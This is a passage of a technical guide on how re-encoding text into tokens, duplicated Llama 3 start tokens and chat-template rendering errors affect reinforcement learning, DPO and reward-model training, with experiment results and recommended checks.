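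Any preference dataset that stores responses as text must be re-encoded into tokens before training, even when developers sampled the responses from the model they are about to train. The model produced exact tokens, but the software saved only the text. Nearly all the evidence on how re-encoding affects training comes from reinforcement learning, where engineers first noticed the effect.

### Retokenization drift

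In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. The mathematics assumes that the trainer uses the same tokens the model sampled. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a 2025 blog post from vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, named the violation of this assumption "retokenization drift". In the post's example, a model writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the encoder later splits it into "HAV" and "ING". Both versions have two tokens, so comparing token counts would not reveal the change.

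The post lists two other sources of drift: software that parses a tool call and writes it out again with different spacing, and chat templates that differ between the sampling and training programs. These usually change the text as well as the tokens. In Dong and Qin's tests, the decoded text stayed the same in 2 of 6 cases when a template was reapplied, and in none of 9 when a tool call was rewritten. In the two cases where the text stayed the same, so did the tokens. "HAVING" is therefore an example of a separate problem, in which the text is identical and only the tokens differ.

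Drift is often said to make training unstable, especially for agents, which call tools over many turns. *AT²PO* (2026) traces an instability in its agent training mainly to drift, and fixes that part of the problem by keeping the sampled tokens. But an agent's conversation passes through templates and tool-call parsers at every turn, so such results can't isolate the damage from lossless re-encoding.

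### How far a split moves one update

Dong and Qin isolated the effect of lossless re-encoding, which changes the tokens but not the text. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, adds three-digit numbers. Starting from one checkpoint, they computed two updates on the same batch of eight responses. For one update they used the tokens as sampled, and for the other they split selected tokens into two pieces, such as "The" into "T" and "he". The prompts, texts and rewards were identical. Re-encoding mostly merges tokens, but splitting them let the researchers choose how many to change and which ones.

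Each update is a long vector ΔW of parameter changes. The distance between two updates, relative to their average length, is

c = ‖ΔW₁ − ΔW₂‖ / ½(‖ΔW₁‖ + ‖ΔW₂‖).

The value of c is 0 for identical updates and about 1.41 for updates of equal length at right angles. The baseline for comparison is an update computed on a different batch from the same task. The ratio R is the average c caused by splitting tokens divided by the average c caused by changing the batch. At R = 1, new token boundaries change the update as much as new data do. This is a high bar because updates on two batches of eight differ a lot. Their average c was 1.160, and the cosine of the angle between them was 0.308.

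Splitting one randomly chosen token per response, about one token in 25, gave R = 0.556. This changed the update more than half as much as using different data would have, even though the text stayed the same. Splitting the earliest token that could be split instead gave 0.715, and splitting the latest gave 0.433.

An early split changes the context of more tokens, but this doesn't fully explain the differences in R. Early, random and late splits still gave different values of R when the same share of the response followed the first split. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the early and late tokens also differ in identity and in the probability the model assigns them.

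R rose with the share of split tokens in all four models that the researchers tested on addition:

| Model | 3% of tokens split | 10% split | About a third split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The Qwen models differ in size by a factor of 16 but show no trend with size. The Llama model was the least sensitive, but it was the only model from its family, so the effect of its vocabulary can't be separated from that of its other differences. For the smallest model, R averaged 0.655 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, slightly lower than the average of 0.717 on addition.

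Most of these runs trained LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model. Training every parameter instead reduced the average R from 0.764 to 0.511. The split changed the update substantially under each of five other training objectives that weight the tokens differently.

### Displacements that add up

A large displacement could still be harmless if its direction were random for each batch, because the errors would average out. To test this, Dong and Qin computed the difference d between the two updates for each batch, starting every update from the same checkpoint. Their alignment statistic ρ is the average dot product of d from two distinct batches, divided by the average squared length of d. It is 0 when the directions are unrelated and 1 when the differences are identical.

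With a third of the tokens split, ρ was 0.145. Splitting only the earliest possible token in each response gave 0.160, and splitting only the latest gave 0.026. The control, which used the differences caused by changing the batch, averaged 0.009. With 3 percent of tokens split, the smallest share tested, ρ was 0.026, which is within the control's variation, so the main evidence for a shared direction is that ρ rises as more tokens are split.

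Even a modest ρ matters when many batches add up. The sum of N differences has a squared length of

N‖d‖² (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ‖d‖² is the average squared length of one. With ρ = 0.145, a hundred differences add up to about 39 times the length of one. If their directions were unrelated, they would add up to 10 times. The formula assumes that all hundred start from the same checkpoint, and in real training every update moves the model. The alignment did persist after more training, at 0.096 and 0.092 on two later checkpoints, but the researchers did not measure whether the direction itself stayed the same.

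The shared direction also suggests that R would be higher with larger batches. R measures the re-encoding error against random differences between batches, which shrink as the batches grow, while the shared part of the error does not. If this holds, R for one early split per response would double at about 158 responses per batch. Nobody has tested this with larger batches.

### How often re-encoding changes anything

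The researchers chose the doses in these experiments. To find the natural rate, they sampled 2,048 responses per model and task, decoded and re-encoded them, and compared the tokens. The table gives the percentage of responses in which at least one token changed.

| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
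| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Only the smallest model produced many such responses, and only on word problems. Affected responses differed in 2.6 tokens on average, so the changed tokens never exceeded 0.08 percent of those sampled. The lowest dose in the update experiments was 3 percent, more than 35 times as high.

A per-token rate can understate how often the problem affects a training step. If affected responses occur independently and make up 5.18 percent of all responses, about one in three batches of eight would contain at least one. At Qwen3-1.7B's rate of 0.39 percent, about one in 32 batches would.

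Of 274 altered stretches of text, re-encoding merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65, as with "HAVING", and split tokens in 8. The sensitivity experiments mostly tested splits, even though re-encoding in pipelines mostly merges tokens. The researchers tried to test merges too, but the sampled responses contained too few pairs of tokens that could be merged. In the batches that contained a merge, the displacement per changed token was of the same order as for a split.

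The audit excluded a few responses whose differences went beyond tokenization. Three Llama responses had spelled out the name of a special token in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding turned that text into the special token itself. In a preference dataset, this would put a structural token in the middle of an answer. This is rare but could do more damage than an ordinary merge, because the model learned to treat such tokens as message boundaries.

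Dong and Qin also tested whether the altered updates lead to a worse model. They trained 18 pairs of Qwen2.5-0.5B models on fixed pools of GSM8K responses, one on the sampled tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 of the 18 pairs, which would be unlikely if the tokenization made no difference (p = 0.031). But its average lead was only 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

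The researchers had preregistered a different main analysis, which excluded pairs in which the model trained on sampled tokens finished below 10 percent accuracy. Excluding those two pairs raises the average lead to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6, which no longer includes zero. The researchers put the result for all pairs first. The exclusion rule drops pairs only when the model trained on sampled tokens does badly, which favors that model, and it had scored lower than its counterpart in both dropped pairs.

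Training was also very noisy. Two runs that differed only in batch order typically ended about 10 points apart in accuracy (a standard deviation of 9.9). The experiment split 125 times the share of tokens that re-encoding changed in the audit's worst case, yet the size of the loss was still unclear after 18 pairs. Re-encoding alone seems unlikely to cause a large loss of accuracy in a pipeline that re-encodes its own model's ordinary English or mathematics. The loss could be larger for text with many rare words or from models that often sample unusual splits.

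### Why reweighting can't repair the update

Reinforcement-learning software often corrects for a mismatch between the sampling and training models by multiplying each token's term by the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two models. This requires the same tokens on both sides, so it can't be applied when one side has "T" and "he" and the other has "The". For a simplified model, Dong and Qin prove that no weights can make the updates for two tokenizations agree, except weights that stop the update altogether.

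Two models initially assign the strings aa, ab, ba and bb the same invented probabilities: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The proof covers any case in which ba and bb have different probabilities. The first model uses a coarse tokenizer that makes each string one token, so the model is a single table of four logits. The second uses a fine tokenizer that makes each letter a token, so it has three tables, one for the first letter, one for the second letter after a, and one for the second letter after b.

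Now the models train on one sampled string, ab.

1. In the coarse model, a gradient step of size λ raises the logit of ab and lowers the logit of every other string in proportion to its probability. The logit of ba falls by 0.5λ and that of bb by 0.1λ. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities therefore changes by λ(0.1 − 0.5) = −0.4λ. With λ = 1, ba goes from 5 times as probable as bb to about 3.4 times.
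2. In the fine model, the step changes the table for the first letter and the table for the second letter after a. It never touches the table after b, which alone determines the ratio between ba and bb. The ratio stays at 5, whatever weights the step gives to the two letters.
3. The two models can agree on this ratio only if λ = 0, which means that the coarse model doesn't move at all.
4. The fine model must then stay still too. Any weight other than zero on the first letter would change the probability of starting with a, and any such weight on the second would change the probability of b after a. All three weights must be zero.

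The argument holds however the weights are computed, so it covers length corrections, clipping, and ratios for single tokens or whole sequences. Suitable nonzero weights can exist if ba and bb are equally probable. From a uniform start, for example, the fine step matches the coarse one if it gives the second letter the weight λ and the first letter the weight log((e^λ + 1)/2). But a weighting rule has to work for every starting distribution.

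A real language model uses the same parameters for all contexts and both tokenizations, rather than a separate table for each, so training on "The" also changes the probability of "T" followed by "he". The proof doesn't rule out a good approximate correction in such a network, but it does show why a weight on the sampled string can't be expected to fix the error. The tokenization also affects how training changes the probabilities of strings that weren't sampled.

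### From reinforcement learning to DPO

The objective in most of these experiments multiplies each response's summed log-probability by its advantage, a number that is positive for responses better than the average for their prompt and negative for worse ones. For two responses with advantages of +1 and −1, the gradient has the direction

∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x).

The first DPO update on a pair has the same direction, so it is reasonable to infer that DPO's first gradient is also sensitive to token boundaries. The closest measurement is a control in which Dong and Qin compared gradients without the optimizer. R was 0.426 with one random split per response, 0.614 with the earliest possible split and 0.268 with the latest.

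These figures don't give the size of the effect on DPO, which no published study appears to have measured. The addition responses had at most 24 tokens, while preference responses often have hundreds, so one changed token would be a much smaller part of the sum. DPO also subtracts one response's log-ratio from the other's, so identical tokens in a shared beginning cancel. After the first step, the weight σ(−m) depends on the log-ratios of the re-encoded tokens, and the study's main training objective has no such log-ratios.

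The subtraction also changes the proof. Suppose the chosen response is ab and the rejected one is aa, with the same invented probabilities as before. In the coarse model, the terms that lowered ba and bb cancel between the two responses, so the ratio between ba and bb stays at 5 in both models and the original contradiction disappears. A different contradiction arises in the total probability of strings that start with a. In the fine model, the shared first letter cancels and this total stays at 0.40, while in the coarse model a step of size 1 raises it to 0.59. Rescaling the fine step can't remove the difference, because the first letter cancels at any scale. Dong and Qin do not treat this case, but applying the DPO gradient to their tables shows that tokenization can change a DPO update even where their proof doesn't apply.

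Reinforcement learning assumes that the model sampled the tokens it trains on, and re-encoding violates this assumption. DPO doesn't need it, because it takes the two responses as fixed data from any source. Scoring "The" where the policy wrote "T" and "he" therefore doesn't break the DPO loss, and may even help. If the policy began one response with the token "The" and the other with "T" and "he", re-encoding gives both the same first token, and that token's contributions to the loss cancel.

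In DPO, re-encoding can instead weaken training against a bad phrase. Suppose the policy usually writes the phrase in an unusual tokenization. Training on the re-encoded text lowers the probability of the canonical tokens, but it makes the unusual tokenization less likely only as far as the model generalizes from one to the other. Repeated rounds of sampling and DPO would not expose the problem, because each round re-encodes the new samples canonically. This too is an inference, and the low rates in the audit suggest that the policy would have to favor the unusual tokenization strongly for the problem to matter.

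A changed token also becomes context for everything after it. Wolf and colleagues tested how this affects later text in OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They split one token at a time, at 526 positions in twenty sentences, and measured the change in the negative log-probability of a fixed continuation. The median change was an increase of 0.11 nats, but 39.2 percent of the splits made the continuation more probable. A few splits had large effects, up to 4.02 nats. Among the splits that made the continuation less probable, the tenth with the largest increases accounted for a third of the total increase.

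If such a split affected only the policy, a 4.02-nat change would shift the implicit reward by 0.40 at β = 0.1. In DPO, the reference model receives the same split token, so the effect cancels at the start of training. Later, only the difference between its effects on the two models remains, but Wolf and colleagues tested only one model at a time. Their result is still a reason not to judge re-encoding by its average effect, since a pair with one unlucky split can behave very differently from the median.

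### Varying the tokenization on purpose

One way to stop a model from reacting to arbitrary token boundaries is to train it on many tokenizations of each text. Wolf and colleagues prove two results about ordinary likelihood training that show where this is safe.

The first concerns the text the model has to predict. Let X be a text and T a tokenization of it, drawn at random from a distribution q(· | X). The average loss then splits into three parts:

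E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(· | X))] + E[KL(q(· | X) ‖ P(· | X))].

The first part is the loss on the text itself. H, the entropy of the random tokenization, measures how unpredictable the tokenization is. The last part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the model matches the probabilities of the random tokenization exactly. If the training program encodes "The" as one token half the time and as "T" and "he" otherwise, H is log 2, or 0.69 nats. No model can avoid this extra loss, because the choice is random. The best a model can do is match the probabilities, and it will then generate odd tokenizations itself.

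The other result is that if only the prompt's tokenization varies and the response keeps its canonical tokens, the entropy term disappears and the lowest possible loss is the same as in normal training. The random choice of tokenization depends only on the prompt text, so it carries no information about the response, and a perfect model can ignore it.

H is zero for an encoder that always returns the same tokens for a given text. By this standard, re-encoding responses before likelihood training is harmless and even tidy, because it gives every text a single tokenization. Keeping the sampled tokens adds only a little entropy at the rates in the audit.

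The propositions don't cover the DPO loss, but they suggest a similar division. Varying the tokenization of the responses would add random differences, unrelated to the preference, to the two log-ratios. Varying the tokenization of the prompt should be safer, provided that both copies of the prompt in a pair are tokenized the same way, so that the two responses start from the same sequence.

### Keeping the sampled tokens

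In reinforcement learning, the standard remedy is to store the token IDs when the model samples them and pass those IDs, not the text, to the trainer. Engineers call this token-in, token-out. Hugging Face's rule is that software should never re-encode tokens it has decoded. A program may decode the model's output to look for a tool call, but it then discards the text and keeps the original tokens in a running buffer. It encodes only new text, such as the tool's response.

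Many programs communicate with models through interfaces that used to return only text. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can also return the token IDs of the prompt and the response if the request sets `return_token_ids`. Training systems from 2026 build on the same idea. *Polar* (2026) copies the sampled tokens from the model server's replies and trains only on those. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses token IDs as the main representation from sampling to training and stores each token's log-probability with them. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a server between the agent and the model that exchanges ordinary messages with the agent, keeps the tokens, and encodes only what is new.

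Few studies compare results with and without the remedy. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal and compared the log-probabilities of the same tokens in the sampling and training software. The average gap fell from 0.021 to 0.013 when they both kept the sampled tokens and replayed the model's internal routing decisions. They did not test the two changes separately, so it is unknown how much of the reduction came from keeping the tokens.

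In a multi-turn conversation, training on the tokens the model originally sampled can put later turns in the wrong context. Suppose a model samples "H" and "AVING" in its first turn, and the software re-encodes them as "HAV" and "ING" before the model generates its second. If the trainer then restores "H" and "AVING", it scores the second turn in a different context from the one in which it was generated. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes training systems that do this.

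Yang and colleagues use this kind of replacement. They checked 1,402 samples and found that none of the tokens used to compute the loss came from re-encoding. This result doesn't cover the context in which the trainer evaluates those tokens.

He and colleagues instead join two turns into one training sequence only if the second prompt begins with the exact tokens of the first turn. Otherwise they start a new sequence. This keeps every context correct but repeats some computation. When they trained a coding agent, only 36 percent of the runs remained a single sequence. The rest were split partly because of re-encoding and partly because the agent summarized its history or started helper agents.

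Most preference pairs contain a single new response, so this dispute matters less for DPO. A pipeline that samples both responses from the policy could save the token IDs of the prompt and responses and pass them directly to the trainer. The trainer would have to accept token IDs instead of strings, and the saved IDs would be valid only while the vocabulary stays the same. Re-encoding may be better for earlier turns in a conversation, because a deployed chat model usually reads its past answers after the software has decoded them to text and encoded them again.

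For much preference data, the trainer cannot reuse the sampled tokens. Human-written answers have none, and the token IDs from a model with another tokenizer refer to a different vocabulary. Token 1169, for example, is "the" in GPT-2 and something unrelated elsewhere. A commercial service may also return only the text of a response. In all these cases, the trainer has to encode the string, and the canonical tokenization is the natural choice because the model has seen it most often.

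Suppose a preference dataset takes its chosen responses from people and its rejected ones from the policy, and the pipeline saves token IDs whenever they are available. Unusual tokenizations would then appear only in the rejected responses. DPO could increase the margin by making those token sequences less probable, without learning anything about answer quality. Encoding both sides from text avoids this imbalance, although it discards the tokens that the policy sampled.

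## Chat templates and the duplicated start token in Llama 3

A chat template inserts special tokens when it converts a conversation to a string, and the tokenizer may then add its own. If both add the same token, or neither adds a needed one, the model receives an unintended token sequence even though the conversation text is correct.

The developers of SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, trained models with the first version of the tokenizer for Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. They later found that the updated tokenizer occasionally put two BOS tokens at the start of a prompt when used with vLLM, and they warned that this can affect evaluation results. They advised anyone testing Llama 3 models with their templates on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, both of which use a language model to judge answers, to keep the old tokenizer.

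### Where the two tokens come from

The first Llama 3 tokenizer on Hugging Face added no BOS token (number 128000) to plain text, although Meta's own code did. In *Update tokenizer_config.json to prepend the bos token*, eduagarcia pointed this out and proposed a fix, adding that the discrepancy didn't affect chats because the chat template already writes a BOS token before the first message. On April 23, Hugging Face employee pcuenq changed the tokenizer to add the token itself, in *Update post-processor to add bos*. *No BOS token added* shows that the old version encodes "Hi" as 13347 and the new one as 128000, 13347.

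The change corrected the encoding of plain text but made it easy to duplicate the BOS token in chats. The chat template already writes the BOS token into the string as text. If software then encodes that string with the tokenizer's default settings, the tokenizer converts the written token to ID 128000 and adds another 128000 in front of it. The number of BOS tokens therefore depends on how the software converts messages to tokens.

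| Route | Old tokenizer | Updated tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Encode plain text without a template | 0 | 1 |
| Render and encode with the template in one step | 1 | 1 |
| Render a string, then encode it with default settings | 1 | 2 |
| Render a string, then encode it with added special tokens switched off | 1 | 1 |

The chat function of vLLM took the third route. In *llm.chat bos token duplicate*, nike00811 (2025) explained that it rendered the conversation as a string and passed it to the ordinary generation function, which encoded it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting prompt began with two start tokens (128000, 128000, 128006, 9125) instead of the one produced by rendering and encoding in a single step (128000, 128006, 9125). The maintainers closed nike00811's proposal a month later because another change was going to fix the problem.

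Whether the second token appears depends on how the text is encoded, which probably explains why SimPO's developers saw it only occasionally. This also confused users of the largest Llama 3.1 model. hpsun reported the duplicate in *two BOS token id is right?*, but another user could not reproduce it, and code posted afterwards gave a single BOS token when the template did the encoding. Training code can make the same mistake with other model families. *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* describes it for a DeepSeek template and adds that TRL's trainer for fine-tuning on example answers also turns on the setting that causes it.

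### How much a second BOS token matters

Nobody appears to have published AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard scores for the same model with one and with two BOS tokens. SimPO's developers warned about the duplicated token but gave no figure for its effect. Their Llama 3 Instruct models scored 33.8 on Arena-Hard when trained with SimPO and 32.6 when trained with DPO, so an effect of little more than a point could reverse the order if it affected only one of the two models.

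The second start token changes what a model writes. A bug report for another inference program compared its output with that of Hugging Face's software, with both always choosing the most probable token. The texts were completely different, but they matched once Hugging Face's software also received the doubled token. This doesn't show that the answers got worse, because one changed word early in an answer can alter everything after it. The likelier cause of the difference is the extra token itself, which every later token can attend to. The report attributed it instead to the shift of all later tokens by one position, but Llama's position encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, which such a shift doesn't change.

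The user kz919 found the duplicate in the example code for Llama 3.2 11B Vision and asked whether it harmed quality. Someone replied that it did not seem to have much impact, but gave no measurements.

A missing BOS token can be more serious than a duplicated one. One user who tested pcuenq's change reported that fine-tuning the Llama 3 base model without the token gave a high loss and an infinite gradient norm, and that the change fixed both. When the token is missing, the sequence starts with an ordinary token, which doesn't happen with a duplicate. Many language models put much of their attention on the first position, so the token there may matter more than others.

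Models don't need a BOS token in principle. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) compared models pre-trained with and without one and found little difference. After the longer of two training runs, they scored 59.13 and 59.03 percent on HellaSwag. This suggests the trouble comes from a mismatch between training and use, though the experiment did not test a model trained with one BOS token and then given two.

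### Rendering a preference pair

Larger errors arise when code applies a template to parts of a conversation separately. In *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?*, a Hugging Face forum user asked why two recipes from the company's examples differed. One rendered the earlier messages, the chosen answer and the rejected answer separately. The other rendered the whole conversation once with each answer, without removing the prompt.

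The table shows what these recipes and some related faults do to the sequence.

| Case | Unscored context | Scored tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rendering | BOS, question, assistant header | answer, end marker |
| Duplicated BOS | BOS, BOS, question, assistant header | answer, end marker |
| Answer rendered alone, Llama 3 | BOS, question | BOS, assistant header, answer, end marker |
| Answer rendered alone, Qwen2.5 | system message, question | default system message, assistant header, answer, end marker |
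| Whole conversation placed after a stored prompt | question | BOS, question, assistant header, answer, end marker |
| Rendered prompt is not a prefix | question, assistant header, reasoning tag | answer without its first letters, end marker |
| Earlier reasoning removed | earlier turns without reasoning, new question, assistant header | final answer, end marker |

When an answer is rendered alone, the template treats it as the first message of a new conversation. Llama 3's template puts a BOS token in front of it. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system message whenever the list of messages has none. *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*, a blog post by a developer of the reinforcement-learning library VeRL, demonstrates Qwen2.5's behavior with a user's message. When "How are you?" is rendered alone, the template adds a system message stating that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba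 Cloud. By the same rule, the template adds this message to an answer rendered alone, so the message ends up between the question and the answer when the two are joined.

The inserted tokens are the same for both answers, so their log-probabilities cancel in the DPO loss, like those of any shared prefix. But every word of each answer now follows a system message or BOS token that will be absent when the model is used. In pre-training, a BOS token often marks the start of a new document, so the model may also give less weight to the question that comes before the token.

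The second recipe stores a whole conversation as each answer, and its result depends on the dataset and the trainer. If the dataset also has a separate prompt and the trainer puts it in front of each rendered conversation, the question appears twice, and the second copy counts as part of the response. Without a separate prompt, the code has to find the beginning that the chosen and rejected entries share. EasyDeL's routine compares them element by element. In lists of messages, each element is a whole message, so the prompt ends just before the answers. In already rendered strings, each element is a character, so any opening words that the answers share become part of the prompt.

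TRL's character-counting method, which EasyDeL copied, works only if the rendered conversation begins with the rendered prompt. Templates for some reasoning models open a reasoning block at the end of the prompt but omit it when they render a finished answer. If the opening tag and its line break take up eight characters and the answer is "The sky is blue.", cutting by length would remove "The sky " and leave "is blue." as the response. The code prevents this by raising an error that prints the rendered prompt and conversation.

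The VeRL post gives a more drastic case. The template of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, keeps the reasoning in an assistant's message only while that message is the last one. In the post's example, the user asks for a short sum, the assistant answers with reasoning, and the user replies "Thank you!" The reply makes the rendered conversation shorter, because the template removes reasoning that is longer than the new turn. Cutting the new rendering at the old one's length to isolate that turn would therefore return an empty string.

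In an ordinary preference pair, the prompt ends with a user's message and the response is one answer. The template then removes earlier reasoning from both the prompt alone and the prompt with the answer, so the prefix test passes. Removing this reasoning is an error only if the deployed system keeps it.

Agent data are harder to handle because one response may contain several assistant messages with tool calls in between. A template like QwQ's keeps only the last message's reasoning, so the loss never covers the reasoning behind the earlier steps. VeRL's developers chose to keep all reasoning during training so that the model learns when and how to reason, and accepted that production systems would still remove it. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), which introduces a library for converting conversations to tokens, also favors keeping the reasoning in reinforcement learning, because the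 model sampled those tokens and deleting them changes the history that the trainer should reproduce.

### Why the reference model does not remove the error

The duplicated start token may affect what the policy learns during training, even though the policy and the reference model normally read the same faulty sequence. The fault cancels from the first margin, but that margin would be zero without the fault too.

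Let c be the correct context and c′ the faulty one, and let r(y) be the reward implied by the annotators' choices. On the faulty data, the policy that DPO aims for satisfies

π(y | c′) = πref(y | c′) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(c′).

The equation describes only answers that follow c′, but users will prompt the model in context c. Because the network shares its parameters between contexts, much of the change from training in c′ carries over to c. None would carry over if the model stored a separate table of probabilities for each context. Presumably more carries over when c′ has one extra BOS token than when it has a stray system message before the answer, but no published experiment seems to have compared the two.

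Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2 in the faulty context and lowers the rejected one's to −1. At β = 0.1, the logged margin is 0.3. In the correct context, the same update might produce only +0.5 and −0.2, a margin of 0.07. These numbers are invented, but in a real run, neither the training logs nor validation with the same template would reveal such a gap.

### Three reward models, three formats

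A reward model also reads the prompt and response as one sequence, and each published model needs the format it was trained on. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the textbook format as a BOS token, the prompt, an EOS token, the response and a final EOS token. It notes that actual models differ and uses each developer's default settings where they exist. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), which compares people's eye movements with the attention of language models, lists the formats used for three reward models.

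| Reward model | Built on | How the input marks the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Special tokens around the role names, and an end-of-turn token after the prompt |
| UltraRM-13b | Llama 2 13B | The ordinary words "Human:" and "Assistant:" |
| Eurus-RM-7b | Mistral 7B | A pair of instruction markers around the prompt, and none around the response |

Software that sends one format to all three will still get a number from each, but the ranking may change with the format.

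Developers handle the BOS token differently even within the Llama family. Skywork, which publishes open reward models, removed the token from the chat templates of its first series so that rendering a conversation and then encoding it would not add the token twice. Users who let the template do the encoding then get no BOS token, and Skywork warns them about this in its instructions. For the second series, Skywork provides sample code that deletes a BOS token from the rendered string before the tokenizer adds its own.

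The research project RLHFlow trained without the BOS token by accident. In *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, ZhaofengWu noticed that RLHFlow's Llama 3 model encodes a user's message starting with token 128006, without the BOS token (128000). The project replied that Meta's tokenizer had changed twice after its work began and that it had adopted only the first fix, so it also deletes the BOS token when it runs its reward model. RLHFlow's template also puts one line break (token 198) after the role header where Meta's puts two (token 271), which the exchange doesn't mention. Adding or removing a BOS token would therefore not be enough to convert one format into the other.

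RLHFlow reported that the BOS token changes reward-model accuracy by less than 1 percent, but did not publish the comparison. Even a difference that small could affect leaderboard rankings, because top scores are close. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5 and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 92.2.

### Tests with the wrong template

Few studies have directly tested preference-trained reward models with a faulty template. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) removed the start or the end marker from the template and rescored the responses. Removing the start marker had little effect, which fits RLHFlow's estimate, but removing the end marker had a large effect, which the next section covers.

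But if that amount varies from prompt to prompt, the fault affects anyone who uses the scores to pick the best responses from a whole dataset. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) shifted scores this way on purpose by subtracting the average score of other responses to the same prompt from each score. Every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but between 23 and 50 percent of the selected responses changed for the six reward models in the main test. The mean helpfulness of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Nobody has shown that a wrong template causes shifts of this kind.

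The wording around an item can matter far more than a BOS token. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on moral judgments. When the text being judged was presented as the answer to a fixed yes/no question, their accuracy on a set of utilitarian comparisons ranged from 0.417 to 0.585, where chance is 0.5. With an instruction that matched the task, it ranged from 0.693 to 0.787. On judgments of long posts, the models stayed near chance with either wording. The test changed ordinary words, which carry meaning, but not the chat markers, so it doesn't measure the effect of a wrong marker.

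The largest published effect of a chat template on a reward comes from robotics. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a video-language model to judge how far a robot has got with a task. The prompt contains the video up to a given moment, then a statement that the robot completes the task, and ends with "The answer is:". The reward is the log-probability of "True" as the next token. For a successful attempt, the reward should rise as the video goes on. Value-order correlation measures this as the rank correlation between the order of the video frames and their rewards, with 1 for perfect agreement.

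They then wrapped the same prompt in each model's chat template.

| Robot dataset | Qwen3-VL-8B, plain | Qwen3-VL-8B, template | Molmo2-8B, plain | Molmo2-8B, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bimanual YAM | 0.947 | 0.269 | 0.570 | 0.408 |
| Franka | 0.943 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.615 |
| Single-arm YAM | 0.946 | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.546 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.500 | 0.652 | 0.523 |

Adding the template lowered the correlation in all six comparisons. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlations on the three datasets were almost equal without the template and far apart with it. The measure depends only on the order of the rewards, so lowering every log-probability by the same amount would not have changed it. The template must have changed the log-probabilities more at some moments of the video than at others.

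This may be because the plain prompt leaves a sentence for the model to finish, while the template starts a new assistant turn, which could plausibly open with many words other than "True". The ablation doesn't test this explanation. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the template partly explains their weak results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface always applies one. On a large collection of robot data, Gemini scored only 0.430 with their method, compared with 0.572 when it wrote out progress estimates as numbers.

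TOPReward uses no preference training or reference model, so we can't assume that a trained reward model or DPO would show a drop of the same size. But the ablation shows that a template can reorder raw token probabilities, which DPO uses to compute its margin.

### Checks that catch these errors

The easiest check, which *Tokenization Gotchas* recommends, is to decode a few finished training examples with the special tokens left visible. Printing the scored tokens separately also helps. A second BOS token or a system message in front of the answer is then easy to see. For model families that use a BOS token, code can also check that every sequence contains exactly one, in the first position. If the template has already added the BOS token, turning off the tokenizer's added special tokens removes the duplicate.

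The prefix test should cover every pair, because a template may behave differently when a conversation contains tool calls or reasoning. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a TRL function that checks whether a template renders earlier messages the same way regardless of what follows. Its example uses Qwen3, whose template inserts an empty reasoning block before a tool call and drops it once the tool's reply arrives. For Qwen3 and many other model families, Hugging Face supplies corrected templates that keep earlier messages fixed and mark which parts the assistant wrote.

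VeRL avoids the problem by rendering each new message after the same short conversation, one system message and one user message, and then removing that conversation from the result. The system message stops the template from adding its own, and the template keeps the new message's reasoning because that message is always last. Because this method relies on templates leaving system and user messages unchanged, VeRL also compares the assembled tokens with an encoding of the full conversation and warns the user if they differ.

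The prefix test can miss errors that affect both sequences, such as a duplicated BOS token at the front or earlier reasoning removed by the template. Prime Intellect uses a round-trip test that renders a conversation with reasoning and tool calls, extracts the assistant's tokens, converts them back into a message and compares it with the original. This test would catch a response that had lost its reasoning or its first letters.

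Neither test compares training with deployment. To do that, an engineer can send the same messages to the program that will serve the model, retrieve the prompt's token IDs, and compare them with the IDs in the training data. This would have exposed the difference between SimPO's training and a vLLM server that added a second BOS token.

A user can check the input format for a published reward model by trying to reproduce its benchmark score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made twelve such comparisons with seven models, and each result was within one point of the published score. Agreement that close makes a badly wrong format unlikely, but an error as small as the one RLHFlow reported for its missing BOS token would also fall within one point.

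## The end-of-sequence token in DPO and reward models

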